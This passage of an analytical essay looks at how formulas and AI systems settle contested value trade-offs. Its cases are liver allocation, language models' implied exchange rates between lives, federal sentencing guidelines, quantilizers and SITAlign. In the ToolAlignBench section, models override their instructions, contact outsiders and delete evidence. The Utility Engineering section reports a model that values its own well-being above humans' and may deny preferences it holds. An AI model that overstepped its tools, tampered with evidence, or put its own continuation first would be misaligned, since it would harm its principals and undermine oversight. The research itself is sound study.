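| What actually happened | 61 | 12% | not given |
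| Version 1, the existing score | 49 | 5% | 4,086 |
| Version 4 | 51 | 3% | 4,131 |
| Version 10 | 42 | 23% | 3,725 |
| Version 14, which the group chose | 48 | 15% | 3,886 |

Version 4 produced the most years of life and version 10 the fewest deaths. Both used the same updated records of patients on the list, but they took the survival curve for a typical patient from different years. That seemingly technical choice moved the cancer patients' share from 3% to 23%. Choosing between the two versions on survival alone would mean deciding whether 406 years of life are worth more than averting nine deaths, or about 45 years per death.

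The group avoided that choice by rejecting both versions on other grounds. Cancer patients made up 21% of the waiting list, so the group considered shares below 10% too low and shares of 23% or 24% too high. The version it eventually recommended averted one more death than the existing score, but produced 200 fewer years of life in the simulation. If the simulation is right, the group gave up a good deal of survival for fairer access, even though the formula includes only survival. The 200 years is a rough estimate because the models are uncertain, and the group also wanted survival curves that doctors found believable.

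The new version took effect in October 2022. In a simulation, it gave 131 livers to patients aged 17 to 49, who had actually received 156. The group accepted this as a result of treating cancer patients, who tend to be older, more fairly. In May 2023, officials set the effect of being in hospital to zero by hand, although it had been a statistically significant predictor for patients without cancer.

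### Which objections would better data answer?

Better data could settle most of the dispute about cancer. Everyone involved wants a correct estimate of how long a patient would live without a transplant, and nobody's values depend on cancer improving survival. So the error, like much of Oregon's first draft, is weak evidence for the argument about optimizers.

Age is harder to classify. If a 30-year-old really survives on the list three times as long as an equally ill 65-year-old, then a rule that helps the person nearest death should favour the 65-year-old. But if the prediction only reflects gaps in the records, it needs correcting. Longer follow-up could show which is true. The five-year limit also arose from a shortage of data, and extending it would bring the score closer to the stated aim of gaining life-years.

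But people who want the most life from each liver may not want to count every year. One person would add up all the years ahead, which favours the young. Another would give equally ill patients the same chance whatever their age, and a third would help whoever is nearest death. All three rankings are admissible, and perfect predictions would not show which is right. Trivedi reported another view among patients, who found the score unfair partly because younger patients were often born with liver disease, while older patients more often got it from drinking. Narayanan and colleagues doubt that any committee would want to set a penalty for drinking.

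Quality of life raises a similar problem. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient groups accepted that fewer people had died waiting, but asked for the scheme to take into account how patients live while they wait. One patient, who had waited more than three years and spent the second unable to do much except sleep on the sofa, wrote, "I wasn't living; I was existing." Giving less weight to years lived in such poor health would help people whose diseases are exhausting but progress slowly, though it might also revive the objection that disabled people raised in Oregon.

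### Did the algorithm create the conflict?

People disagreed about age before the algorithm existed. Every surgeon who chose between a young patient and an old one had to act on some view about age, and the 2015 warning came three years before the score ranked any patients. The old system also favoured some people, including those who lived in the right zone. But its effects were spread across many decisions by different doctors, so a patient who lost out would have struggled to show why.

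A formula is easier to question than a surgeon's judgement because people can rerun it with a different age. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist who worked with Attia, built a web page that calculates the score, and Meredith used it to find out how heavily age counted. In this sense the algorithm revealed the conflict, though officials deserve limited credit. Meredith said when she asked the health service for an explanation, it repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand.

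The algorithm also changed who lost. It widened the gap in waiting times and applied the same preference across the country. A national appeals panel could consider unusual cases for admission to the waiting list, but patients already on the list could not appeal against their priority. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a statement from September 2025, says that the livers still allocated by individual centres had been "a lifeline" for some patients because doctors could use them to make up for the score. So the algorithm gave younger patients a new reason to pursue an existing disagreement about what a young person's years are worth.

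Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the appearance of data-driven decisions helped officials agree, because it hid the value judgements and avoided an endless debate. If they are right, the score was itself an incompletely theorized agreement. People could accept "transplant benefit" as long as they did not work out what it implied for a particular 30-year-old.

A review that began in 2025 has reopened the question. According to PSC Support, its draft recommended a simpler score based on need that would include measures of quality of life, give extra points for some diagnoses, and not use age as an unadjusted variable. It also proposed appeals over priority and a public calculator. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe served on the group that revised the score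 in 2021 and co-wrote the critical studies of 2023 and 2024. He and his colleagues will have to decide how many points a diagnosis is worth, and the proposed calculator should let patients look this up.

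## How language models fill gaps in the values they are given

Sarah Meredith could find out how heavily her age counted because the liver score is a formula that a surgeon could put on a web page. Nobody can look up such a weight in a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model first learns to predict text from an enormous amount of writing. Its developer then trains it to follow the judgements of human raters and a document of written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. A principle such as "be helpful" or "avoid harm" doesn't set an exchange rate between death and disability, or between one person's life and another's. But a model will usually answer if someone insists on a comparison, and researchers have tried to work out the exchange rates implied by thousands of such answers.

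### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth, and showed them two at a time to 23 models. Each model had to say which outcome it would prefer, and could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options. They then looked for the set of utilities, or numbers for how strongly a model favours each outcome, that best fitted its answers under the formula

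probability of choosing X over Y = Φ((μ_X − μ_Y) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²)).

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much its utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ turns the result into a probability. If the averages are equal, the model picks each outcome half the time. If they differ by the combined spread in the denominator, it picks the one with the higher average 84% of the time.

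The formula would fit badly if a model had no settled ranking and often chose X over Y, Y over Z, and then Z over X. For the largest models, less than 1% of the sampled triples formed such cycles.

To estimate exchange rates, they varied the number of lives at stake in each country and fitted a curve,

utility of saving *N* lives = *a* ln *N* + *b*.

Suppose *a* is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and *b* is 2.3 higher for Japan. Saving ten Americans then has the same utility as saving one Japanese person, because ln 10 is about 2.3. The researchers found roughly this rate for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They also found that it would trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist's, and that it valued its own well-being, measured in QALYs, above that of a middle-class American. They add that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly.

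Probably nobody at OpenAI chose these rates, just as nobody proposed Oregon's exchange rate between tooth caps and lives. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the rates come from the text models learn from, partly because the models' answers grew more similar as the models became more capable, whichever company had built them.

GPT-4o's rates may also resemble Oregon's first draft in being wrong by everyone's standards. Some people would put their compatriots first, but few would agree with GPT-4o's ranking, which puts Pakistani lives above Chinese lives and Chinese lives above American ones. Its utility curve is also strange, because going from one life saved to ten adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. A health agency that counts DALYs gives the thousandth life the same weight as the first. So the rates are better evidence that training can fill a gap with an accidental ranking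 than that it taught the model one side of an existing dispute.

Mazeika and colleagues tried replacing the accidental rankings with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, another language model played six citizens based on profiles in American census data. Votes by a real assembly could have set the exchange rates through a fair procedure, but this new ranking also came from a model's guesses about what people want.

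### When a model can decline to choose

The forced choice between "A" and "B" may have created some of these preferences. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) had GPT-4o compare lives in the same 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale, GPT-4o had to lean towards one country or the other, and it again favoured some nationalities. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose "No preference" for every pair of countries in every trial.

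This is a serious problem for the claim that the unequal rates are GPT-4o's real values. But the missing option can't be the whole explanation, because a forced choice can also record indifference. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o either $3,000 or a car, it always answered "A", whichever was listed first. When they raised the sum to $10,000 it always took the money, and when they lowered it to $1,000 it always took the car. Always answering "A" seems to be how the model expresses indifference, and averaging over both orders turns it into a 50–50 split. If GPT-4o had been indifferent between nationalities in this way, the averages should have been equal, and they were not.

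Perhaps GPT-4o favours some countries when it has to choose but reports no preference when it is allowed to. It may also have learned in training that lives of every nationality are equal, or only that it should say so. Which answer matters depends on how people use the model. A chatbot can simply respond that all lives count equally, but a system that offers a donor liver to one of two patients has to choose between them. It could still draw lots, as the British scheme does for patients with variant syndromes, so nobody has to act on a weak preference that a model shows when a survey forces it to choose.

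Other models also often give neutral answers when these are allowed. *Mind the Gap* (2026) offered 24 models the answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends" in addition to the two options. When asked for their preferences, the models gave one of these neutral answers 48.2% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. The two answers differ in meaning. A doctor who thinks two patients have equal claims can toss a coin, but one who thinks the choice depends on other facts about them needs to learn those facts first. A forced choice hides this difference, which partial rankings are meant to preserve.

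### The same lives in a school essay and a video script

Mazeika and colleagues found that their results barely changed when they translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, or placed a software bug report before the questions. But a model in use usually makes choices while doing a task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) therefore asked models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and also with no task. They collected 122,500 choices among 50 outcomes from each of five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

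The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between tasks, with saving a life above receiving money and receiving money above going into debt. The rankings from any two tasks had an average correlation of 0.96, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of tasks. The exchange rates were even less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. For six of seven world regions, Claude ranked stopping a modification of the AI above preventing one death there in the school essay. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other settings.

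A factor of 2.5 can easily change a decision. Programme A averts 100 deaths, and programme B averts 1,000 years of disability. If a model's choices in one type of document implied that a death counts as much as 6 years of disability, the 100 deaths would count as 600 years and the model would favour B. If its choices in another type of document implied 15 years, the deaths would count as 1,500 years and it would favour A. Neither the health department nor the people affected would have any reason to expect the type of document to matter.

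The exact figures need caution. Trhlik and colleagues divide one outcome's utility by another's, with "no change" fixed at zero, whereas the American and Japanese figures are numbers of lives that the model treats as equivalent. A ratio of utilities also becomes very large when the divisor is close to zero, which probably explains why some pairs changed by a factor of more than 100. The median is less affected by this. When the researchers compared lives only with large sums of money, the rate still varied by a factor of 1.89. They could not tell whether a model's preferences had changed or only its prediction of what readers of a school essay or a Reddit post expect.

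A developer could try to avoid the problem by asking the model what a particular person wants and using that person's exchange rate. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's answers fit together. If a model estimates that a woman would pay up to £300 for a desk and £200 for a chair, for example, it should also estimate that she would pay up to £100 to swap the chair for the desk. They found that no single set of utilities could faithfully summarize the models' answers. An optimizer that relied on these answers could make different choices for the same woman depending on how it queried the model about her.

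These findings weaken the comparison between a language model and an objective with a fixed weight. If the weight depends on the setting, one side may lose in news articles and the other in school essays, much as different doctors favoured different patients under the old liver system. A weight that varies in this way is no fairer than a fixed one and is harder to challenge.

### Choosing an outcome without working for it

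The models' choices might also have little to do with what they pursue. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the forced-choice method on seven newer models, though not the strongest available. They asked about religions, countries, animal species and political policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held out of the fitting, so the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues reported was not limited to GPT-4o and other models of its time.

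The researchers then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In one version of the task, the model had ranked that outcome highly, and in another it had ranked it low. Three other models judged the work and were not told which outcome each piece was meant to fund.

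Work for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models did no better work even when it could save 1,000 lives than when nothing was at stake. Urging them to make an effort raised the win rate to 76.8%, so they were capable of better work. When winning would fund something harmful, their work got worse, beating work with no outcome attached only 40.5% of the time.

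So a high utility does not seem to motivate a model the way a strong desire motivates a person. This eases the worry that GPT-4o secretly works to benefit Japan, but it is less reassuring when someone asks a model to choose, because the choice itself can decide who gets the money. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

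In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the options, and none of the models searched for better ones or tried to advance a single agreed goal such as reducing disease. The results therefore bear on step 3 of the argument, since a model that consistently favors one outcome over another is acting on some exchange rate, whether or not anyone wrote it down. They provide almost no evidence on whether greater optimization pressure makes disagreement worse. Larger models gave more decisive and consistent answers in *Utility Engineering*, but a larger model comparing two given outcomes is not searching harder than a small one.

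### When stated principles conflict

The written principles leave exchange rates open. In other cases, the principles cover the situation but conflict with each other. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) examined such conflicts by generating more than 300,000 scenarios that required a model to put one value ahead of another, and comparing the responses of twelve leading models.

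Models from different developers differed systematically in which values they put first, even where the developers had similar aims in training. These differences alone don't show a gap in any specification, since the companies could have written different priorities. Stronger evidence is that the models violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often where they disagreed most. The researchers traced the problems to contradictory principles, ambiguous passages, and guidance too coarse to distinguish a good response from a poor one. They propose using disagreement between models to find the passages that need rewriting. Oregon's commissioners had to read 709 lines to find the strange rankings, and reviewers could use a method like this to decide where to look. But it would miss any gap that all the models filled in the same way. Since the scenarios were designed to produce conflicts, the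 numbers don't show how often users run into one.

*ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) gives models tools to act on a conflict. In one kind of scenario, a model working for a drug company has to summarize internal documents and write a log. The documents are marked strictly confidential and reveal that the company has distributed expired medicine. The model can also send emails, export documents, and change or delete files. People who all want less disease could disagree about a side constraint here. Some would want the model to warn the regulator, while others would want it to respect confidentiality and leave the decision to the company's own staff.

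The researchers wrote 64 scenarios with evidence of wrongdoing and 64 similar ones without it, across 16 fields, and ran each model five times on every scenario. They counted an override whenever a model contacted outsiders or used a tool that its task ruled out. Some of the results, over all 128 scenarios, were:

| | Any override | Contacted outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.3% | 0.3% |
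| GPT-4o-mini | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 27.5% | 14.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43.4% | 26.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 47.7% | 14.4% |

If a company replaced GPT-5-mini with Gemma and kept the same instructions, its assistant would therefore go from almost never reporting the company to reporting it in about a quarter of all runs.

Some overrides do not reflect a judgement about values. Across all the models, evidence of wrongdoing raised the rate of contact with outsiders from 2.8% to 13.0%, which would fit a response to a public threat. But it also raised the rate of tampering with evidence from 9.9% to 32.2%, and tampering such as deleting a report about expired medicine protects only the company. One model, Qwen-Coder-32B, overrode its instructions in 42% of the runs that contained no wrongdoing, which looks more like carelessness with tools. The models are small and were told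 that nobody would monitor their outputs, so the rates may not carry over to stronger models or to ordinary workplaces.

The researchers also tested versions of four models from which other developers had removed much of the trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. In the wrongdoing scenarios, this cut the rate at which Mistral contacted outsiders from 27.5% to 0.3% and Gemma's rate from 43.4% to 6.9%, but hardly affected Llama's. For Mistral and Gemma at least, training meant to stop a model from helping criminals seems to have also determined when it would report its employer.

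### Would a written order of priorities help?

*The Specification Trap* argues that putting values into words doesn't remove the need to weigh them. A model told to be helpful and harmless learns some way of weighing the two in training, which the paper argues is worse than an explicit weight because even the developers can't read it. Training on human ratings has a similar effect. If raters disagree about an answer, the developer averages their scores or follows the majority, so a view that most raters reject may lose every time.

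Developers can reply that they can state the order of their principles. Keluskar and colleagues suggest that GPT-5-mini overrode its instructions so rarely because OpenAI trained it on an explicit hierarchy, in which instructions from whoever sets up the system come before those of users and anything the model reads in a document. They didn't test this by changing the training, and GPT-4o-mini also overrode its instructions fairly rarely, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. If it is right, a clear order of priorities can make a model predictable in the kind of case that *The Specification Trap* says principles cannot decide.

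They also describe how OpenAI's training weighs helpfulness against safety:

reward = helpfulness × safety.

The helpfulness and safety scores are multiplied, so an answer that scores zero for safety gets no reward however helpful it is. This works much like a side constraint. If the scores were added, a very helpful answer could make up for being unsafe. Between the extremes, the formula also sets how much of one score makes up for a loss in the other. An answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety gets 0.72, the same as one that scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety. Someone who thinks safety matters twice as much would rank the second answer higher, and nothing in the meanings of "helpful" and "harmless" makes that ranking wrong.

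*The Specification Trap* argues that if a rule is added for settling conflicts, people will disagree about it for the same reasons they disagreed about the values. That seems right. A regulator and a drug company, for example, would probably not agree that the company's instructions should come first. But they could at least read the rule and argue about it, which they can't do with a weighting hidden in a neural network. The paper also accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for systems with a narrow task and human monitoring.

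A hierarchy of instructions also determines only whom the model should obey. If a health department sets up a system and tells it to reduce disease, that instruction takes priority over requests from patients and instructions in documents. But the model still has to choose between programmes A and B, and the department's instruction doesn't specify how to weigh their outcomes against each other.

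## Settling for good enough: past practice in sentencing, and quantilizers

A health department that satisfices can stop at the first programme that is good enough, without comparing A with B. The American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon named satisficing in the 1950s. He thought people usually choose this way because they lack the time and information to find the best option. For example, someone who needs a flat by September takes the first one that is dry, affordable and close to work. She doesn't have to decide how much extra commuting a second bedroom is worth, and she can share the flat with someone who would decide that differently.

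Suppose the department accepts any programme that averts at least 50 deaths and 400 years of disability. Programme A averts 100 deaths but no disability, and programme B averts 1,000 years of disability but no deaths, so both fail. The department then finds programme D, which averts 60 deaths and 500 years of disability, and stops looking. Someone who thinks a death is as bad as 5 years of disability scores A at 500, D at 800 and B at 1,000. Someone who thinks it is as bad as 30 years scores B at 1,000, D at 2,300 and A at 3,000. Neither person ranks D first, but both give it more than three quarters of their favourite's score.

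They still have to agree on the two minimums. The officials who wrote the US federal sentencing guidelines had a similar problem with hundreds of crimes, and solved much of it by looking at the sentences judges had already given.

### Average sentences instead of a theory of punishment

In 1974, fifty federal judges each sentenced the same twenty offenders from identical reports. Breyer (1998) recalls in *Federal Sentencing Guidelines Revisited* that one judge gave a defendant three years and another gave the same defendant twenty. The Justice Department later ran a similar study with 208 judges, who were unanimous in only 3 of 16 invented cases on whether to send the offender to prison.

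Congress responded with the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which passed the Senate by 91 votes to 1. The Act created the US Sentencing Commission, with seven voting members, to write guidelines that judges would have to follow in ordinary cases. The guidelines had to serve four purposes: just punishment, deterrence, rehabilitation, and incapacitation (preventing dangerous people from committing more crimes). The Act didn't settle how to weigh these purposes when they conflicted, which left the agreement incompletely specified.

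Some people urged the Commission to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved. But the commissioners disagreed about the ranking, according to Sunstein, who draws on the account of Stephen Breyer, a commissioner who later joined the Supreme Court. Ranking crimes might also have made sentences harsher and harsher, because somebody could insist that each new crime was worse than the ones already on the list. Other people wanted sentences that deterred crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had data linking small differences in punishment to the amount of crime. Breyer's explanation for why the Commission hadn't worked out a rational system was "we couldn't".

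The commissioners therefore started from average past sentences. They analysed 10,000 detailed reports on offenders and briefer records of about 40,000 convictions, and estimated how long people had actually served for each common type of crime. Their sample included 1,110 robberies, of which 40 involved an injury and three a death. Because deaths were so rare, the robbery guideline added to the sentence for an injury but didn't mention death. If someone died in a robbery, prosecutors could bring a separate charge or the judge could depart from the guideline.

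The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Historical Introduction to the Guidelines Manual* (2025) reprints the commissioners' original argument that they didn't need to choose between desert and crime control, because the two usually lead to similar sentences. Believers in desert could admit that they didn't know exactly what each crime deserved, and believers in crime control that they lacked data. Both might then accept the distinctions that judges and legislators had drawn over the years. The Commission hoped to satisfy people who thought that "the best is often the enemy of the good". It satisficed when six of its seven members stopped looking for the best theory of punishment and accepted a workable set of sentences.

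### Departures, a dissent and what happened later

The commissioners departed from the averages for some crimes. Congress had required longer sentences for drug crimes in 1986, and the Commission itself substantially raised sentences for murder, assault and rape. Judges had often given probation for fraud, tax evasion and insider trading, but the Commission wanted at least a short prison term. It argued that courts had punished these crimes less than equally serious ones, and that the certainty of prison would deter people. The commissioners could set aside theories of desert and deterrence when they copied an average, but they needed both to explain why an average was too low.

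The seventh commissioner, law professor Paul Robinson, voted against the guidelines. In *Dissenting View of Commissioner Paul H. Robinson* (1987), he argued that the average of two sensible sentences may not be sensible. Suppose a young addict sells drugs to acquaintances to pay for his own. One judge might send him to prison for ten years to deter other sellers, while another might give him six months followed by treatment. The average is just over five years, which Robinson thought would be too short to be a strong deterrent and would not cure the addiction.

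Robinson proposed his own draft in 1986, which added punishment for each harm an offender caused. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Preliminary Observations of the Commission on Commissioner Robinson's Dissent* (1987), the draft found no significant support, and its formulas required judges to multiply fourth roots. The majority called it "a kind of academic fantasy" and said their task was to produce a practical document, not a perfect one. They had a point, but the flaws in Robinson's draft don't show that the average of past sentences is a good sentence.

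Robinson also complained that the averages covered only people who had gone to prison, when about half of offenders received other penalties. The research director told him that the staff had sometimes allowed for this, but he couldn't find out how. Two other commissioners replied that removing extremes was bound to reduce the use of probation, and that making prison more certain would deter more crime. If two of four similar offenders would have received probation and the other two four years, giving all four the average sends each to prison for two years. The total time served is the same, but the result goes against the view of anyone who thinks some of them should stay out of prison.

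Past practice also had its injustices. Breyer mentions that black defendants convicted of bank robbery in the South were likely to spend an extra thirteen months in prison. A common guideline can close that gap, and the guidelines barred judges from departing from them because of race. But if courts had punished a crime severely because of who usually committed it, a guideline based on the average past sentence would apply that severity to everyone convicted of it. Sunstein concedes that the Commission may have built ignorance, confusion or prejudice into the guidelines.

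The guidelines bound judges from 1987 until 2005, but they changed throughout that time. The Commission can propose amendments every year, which take effect unless Congress stops them. Congress also passed mandatory minimum sentences, which override the guidelines, and by 1991 there were nearly 100. Breyer thought these minimums distorted the whole scheme, because legislators usually considered one crime at a time. By 1998 the guidelines had also doubled in length from about 200 pages, and he wanted to remove many of the finer distinctions because their precision was false. Wright's *Rules for Sentencing Revolutions*, a review of a 1998 book criticizing the guidelines, observed that many people thought the sentencing revolution had become a Reign of Terror.

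In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a judge could not increase a mandatory guideline sentence because of facts that no jury had found and the defendant had not admitted. Breyer and a majority of the justices made the guidelines advisory, as FindLaw's *The Supreme Court's Sentencing Guidelines Decision* explains, when they could have stopped judges from finding such facts. The Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' group, published an article complaining that "luck-of-the-draw sentencing was back".

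*Booker* was about the right to a jury, so it doesn't show that the compromise between desert and deterrence had failed. The mandatory minimums are better evidence that it had. The Senate had voted for the compromise almost unanimously, yet legislators who wanted severe punishment for a particular crime didn't feel bound by an average of past sentences. Still, the guidelines remain in use after nearly forty years, which is a long time for a compromise that its drafters described as a first step.

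### How a quantilizer works

A machine could meet a minimum target in an alarming way. If it may choose any plan that averts 1,000 DALYs, it could hand out bed nets or lock everyone in a city indoors for a month. Both plans meet the target, so a plain satisficer has no reason to prefer the bed nets. It might even prefer confinement if that made the result more certain.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, designed the quantilizer to make drastic choices less likely. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with a machine that has to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. Taylor's proposal has four steps.

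1. Start with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each plan that someone might ordinarily choose. For a health department, this could come from the plans its officials tend to propose.
2. Rank the plans by the objective.
3. Keep only the top fraction *q* of the distribution.
4. Choose one of the remaining plans at random, in proportion to its original probability.

Suppose officials are equally likely to propose any of 1,000 plans, and *q* is 0.01. The quantilizer keeps the ten plans with the highest scores and picks one at random. Each of those ten now has a 1/10 chance of being picked instead of 1/1,000, so it is 100 times as likely as before. The other 990 have no chance. In general, no plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before.

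This leads to a limit on harm. Let P(*a*) be the probability that officials choose plan *a*, let Q(*a*) be the probability that the quantilizer does, and let *h*(*a*) be the harm the plan does, which is never negative. Since Q(*a*) is at most P(*a*)/*q* for every plan,

expected harm = Σ Q(*a*) *h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ P(*a*) *h*(*a*).

The sum on the right is the expected harm from the officials' own choices. If that sum is 0.001 and *q* is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.1. If harm is 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise, a disaster with one chance in 1,000 under the officials has at most one chance in ten under the quantilizer. The chance reaches that limit if the only disastrous plan is among the ten with the highest scores. A maximizer would always choose the disastrous plan if it scored highest.

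The value of *q* sets how much improvement to seek and how much risk to accept. Suppose there are very many possible plans, and Ruth's scores for them again follow a normal distribution with average 0 and standard deviation 1.

| *q* | Ruth's expected score | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 100% |

At *q* = 1, the system only imitates the officials. Each tenfold cut in *q* multiplies the possible risk by ten but adds less to Ruth's score than the cut before. *When to use quantilization* describes Jessica Taylor's proof that no other method gets a higher expected score without making some plan more than 1/*q* times as likely as it would be if the officials chose. This is because any other method within that limit leaves some probability on a lower-ranked plan that could be moved to a higher-ranked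 one.

### Does a quantilizer avoid taking sides?

A quantilizer limits harm without anyone having to specify the harm, which is a considerable advantage for people who have agreed on a goal but not on its limits. The limit holds for any harm the parties care about, even if they would describe it differently or have not thought of it yet. Suppose Omar objects to compulsory vaccination, and officials propose it in only one plan in 1,000. With *q* at 0.01, the quantilizer will choose it at most one time in ten. If officials would never propose it, the quantilizer will never choose it. The quantilizer therefore keeps to any side constraint that all the officials observe, even an unwritten one.

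The ranking in the second step still depends on somebody's weights. When Ruth and Omar had to divide a budget between malaria and depression, a maximizer with Ruth's weights and linear returns gave malaria everything, which scored 0.90 for Omar. Suppose officials always give malaria between 40% and 60% of the budget, with every share in that range equally likely. A quantilizer with Ruth's weights and a *q* of 0.01 would give malaria almost 60%, which scores about 0.94 for Omar. He does better than with the maximizer, but the budget still favours Ruth every year. His improvement also depends on the officials being moderate, since the quantilizer could give malaria the whole budget if they sometimes did.

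Past officials may have been unjust as well as moderate. Suppose a quantilizer copied American state hospitals after *Buck v. Bell*, and one in twenty of their plans included forced sterilization. With *q* at 0.01, the limit on the probability of choosing such a plan would be 0.05/0.01, or 5, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. The Sentencing Commission at least averaged past practice and then corrected parts of it, whereas a quantilizer picks from the plans that score highest on its goal.

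The guarantee also fails if people count harms and benefits together. If half of the officials' plans had side effects worth +1 and the other half −1, the average would be zero, yet the quantilizer might choose only from the bad half. People therefore have to count harms separately, and the officials' ordinary choices must cause very little harm. Such low harm is more plausible for a plan to distribute bed nets than for a plan that could change the whole economy.

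Long plans are riskier too. If a system takes ten steps in a row and quantilizes each one separately at *q* = 0.01, it could make a particular sequence 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as likely as an official would. Applying *q* once to the whole plan restores the limit, but this requires a reliable base distribution of whole plans.

*Explained simply quantilizers*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests choosing *q* according to one's tolerance for risk. It also calls the chance of an extreme action minuscule, which is true only if *q* is much larger than the chance that ordinary people would take that action. Ruth and Omar may also disagree about *q*. If Ruth expects that a bold plan would save her sister, she may want a *q* of 0.001, while Omar may think even 0.1 is too risky.

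### Minimum scores for language models

Developers of language models often score answers on several qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and maximize a weighted sum of the scores. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) proposes SITAlign, a method inspired by Simon, which maximizes one quality and requires the others to reach a minimum. The researchers first had a small model answer a set of questions and scored each answer for harmlessness, from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers that scored −12 or higher to be harmless. The researchers took this as evidence that raising the score much further is often unnecessary.

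SITAlign works while a model is writing, so it needs no retraining. At every step, it considers ten likely next words or parts of words, estimates how the finished answer would score after each one, and favours those with a high value of

helpfulness + *λ* × harmlessness.

If the answer would meet the minimum anyway, *λ* is 0 and extra harmlessness gets no weight. If it wouldn't, SITAlign estimates how large *λ* must be to reach the minimum. It also penalizes choices the model would ordinarily be unlikely to make, which keeps the model near a base distribution, much as a quantilizer does.

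The researchers compared SITAlign with MOD, a method that maximizes a weighted sum. They set the minimum so that GPT-4 would judge SITAlign's answers at least as harmless as an ordinary model's about half the time. SITAlign's answers then matched or beat the ordinary model's on helpfulness 22.3% more often than MOD's did. In a similar test with a minimum for humour, SITAlign beat MOD by about 10%. MOD did better on harmlessness and humour, as expected, since it keeps rewarding them. Raising SITAlign's minimum made its answers less helpful.

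SITAlign therefore makes a different trade-off from MOD, but it still has an exchange rate. If *λ* is 0.5, it gives up half a point of helpfulness for one point of harmlessness. Nobody picks that rate directly, because it follows from the minimum. The minimum applies to an average over possible answers, so a particular answer can fall below it.

The researchers say that a suitable minimum isn't particularly hard to find, and that developers can use GPT-4's judgements to find one. That may be true when people agree about what is harmful. But a doctor who wants frank information about overdoses and a parent who wants a chatbot to refuse such questions would probably set different minimums.

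Simon's satisficer would stop at an answer that was helpful enough, whereas SITAlign keeps maximizing helpfulness. The researchers leave open whether their minimums would prevent the harm from pursuing a flawed score too far. Their experiments used small models choosing among likely words, which is little evidence of how well minimums would work under a much more intensive search.

### People who need more than good enough

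The health department's minimums also imply exchange rates between deaths and years of disability, and the rates are strange. Suppose the department finds programme E, which averts 49 deaths and 5,000 years of disability. E misses the minimum for deaths averted by one, so the department chooses D, which averts 60 deaths and 500 years. This choice treats 11 deaths as worse than 4,500 years of disability, or more than 400 years per death. The person whose exchange rate is 5 and the person whose rate is 30 would both much prefer E, but the minimums they agreed on to avoid a dispute rule it out.

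Stopping early can also break the original agreement. Programme C averts 120 deaths and 1,100 years of disability for the same money as D. If the department finds D first and stops, 60 people die whom C would have saved, and no party to the agreement thinks that is better. The department could keep looking as long as it finds programmes that are better on both counts. It would then end up with C if C is available. If C isn't available, the search may end at a programme that averts more deaths or at one that averts more disability, depending on which the department finds first. Whoever arranges the list of programmes could then decide the result, unless the department shuffles the list.

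Some people need a programme that officials wouldn't ordinarily propose. A quantilizer that starts from existing health plans may propose distributing more bed nets, but it is unlikely to find a cure for motor neurone disease, because hardly any existing plan contains one. It would also seldom propose a drug that slows ageing, so people could put off the argument about whether ageing is a disease. A healthy taxpayer may be content with these limits, but a patient with two years to live probably won't be.

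## Leaving contested choices to people: Boston's school timetable, and the off-switch game

Unlike a quantilizer, a machine that defers can search without restriction, because it carries out only what the parties agree on and passes contested choices to people. If it finds programme C, which is better than A and B on every count, it can go ahead with C. If only A and B are available, it describes both to the health department, which chooses between them.

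When a law rests on an incompletely theorized agreement, an agency normally turns a phrase like "a margin of safety" into a number, and a company or residents' group that dislikes the number can challenge it in court. Boston found it much harder to get contested choices to the right people in time when it used an algorithm to redesign its school day in 2017.

### A new timetable for 125 schools

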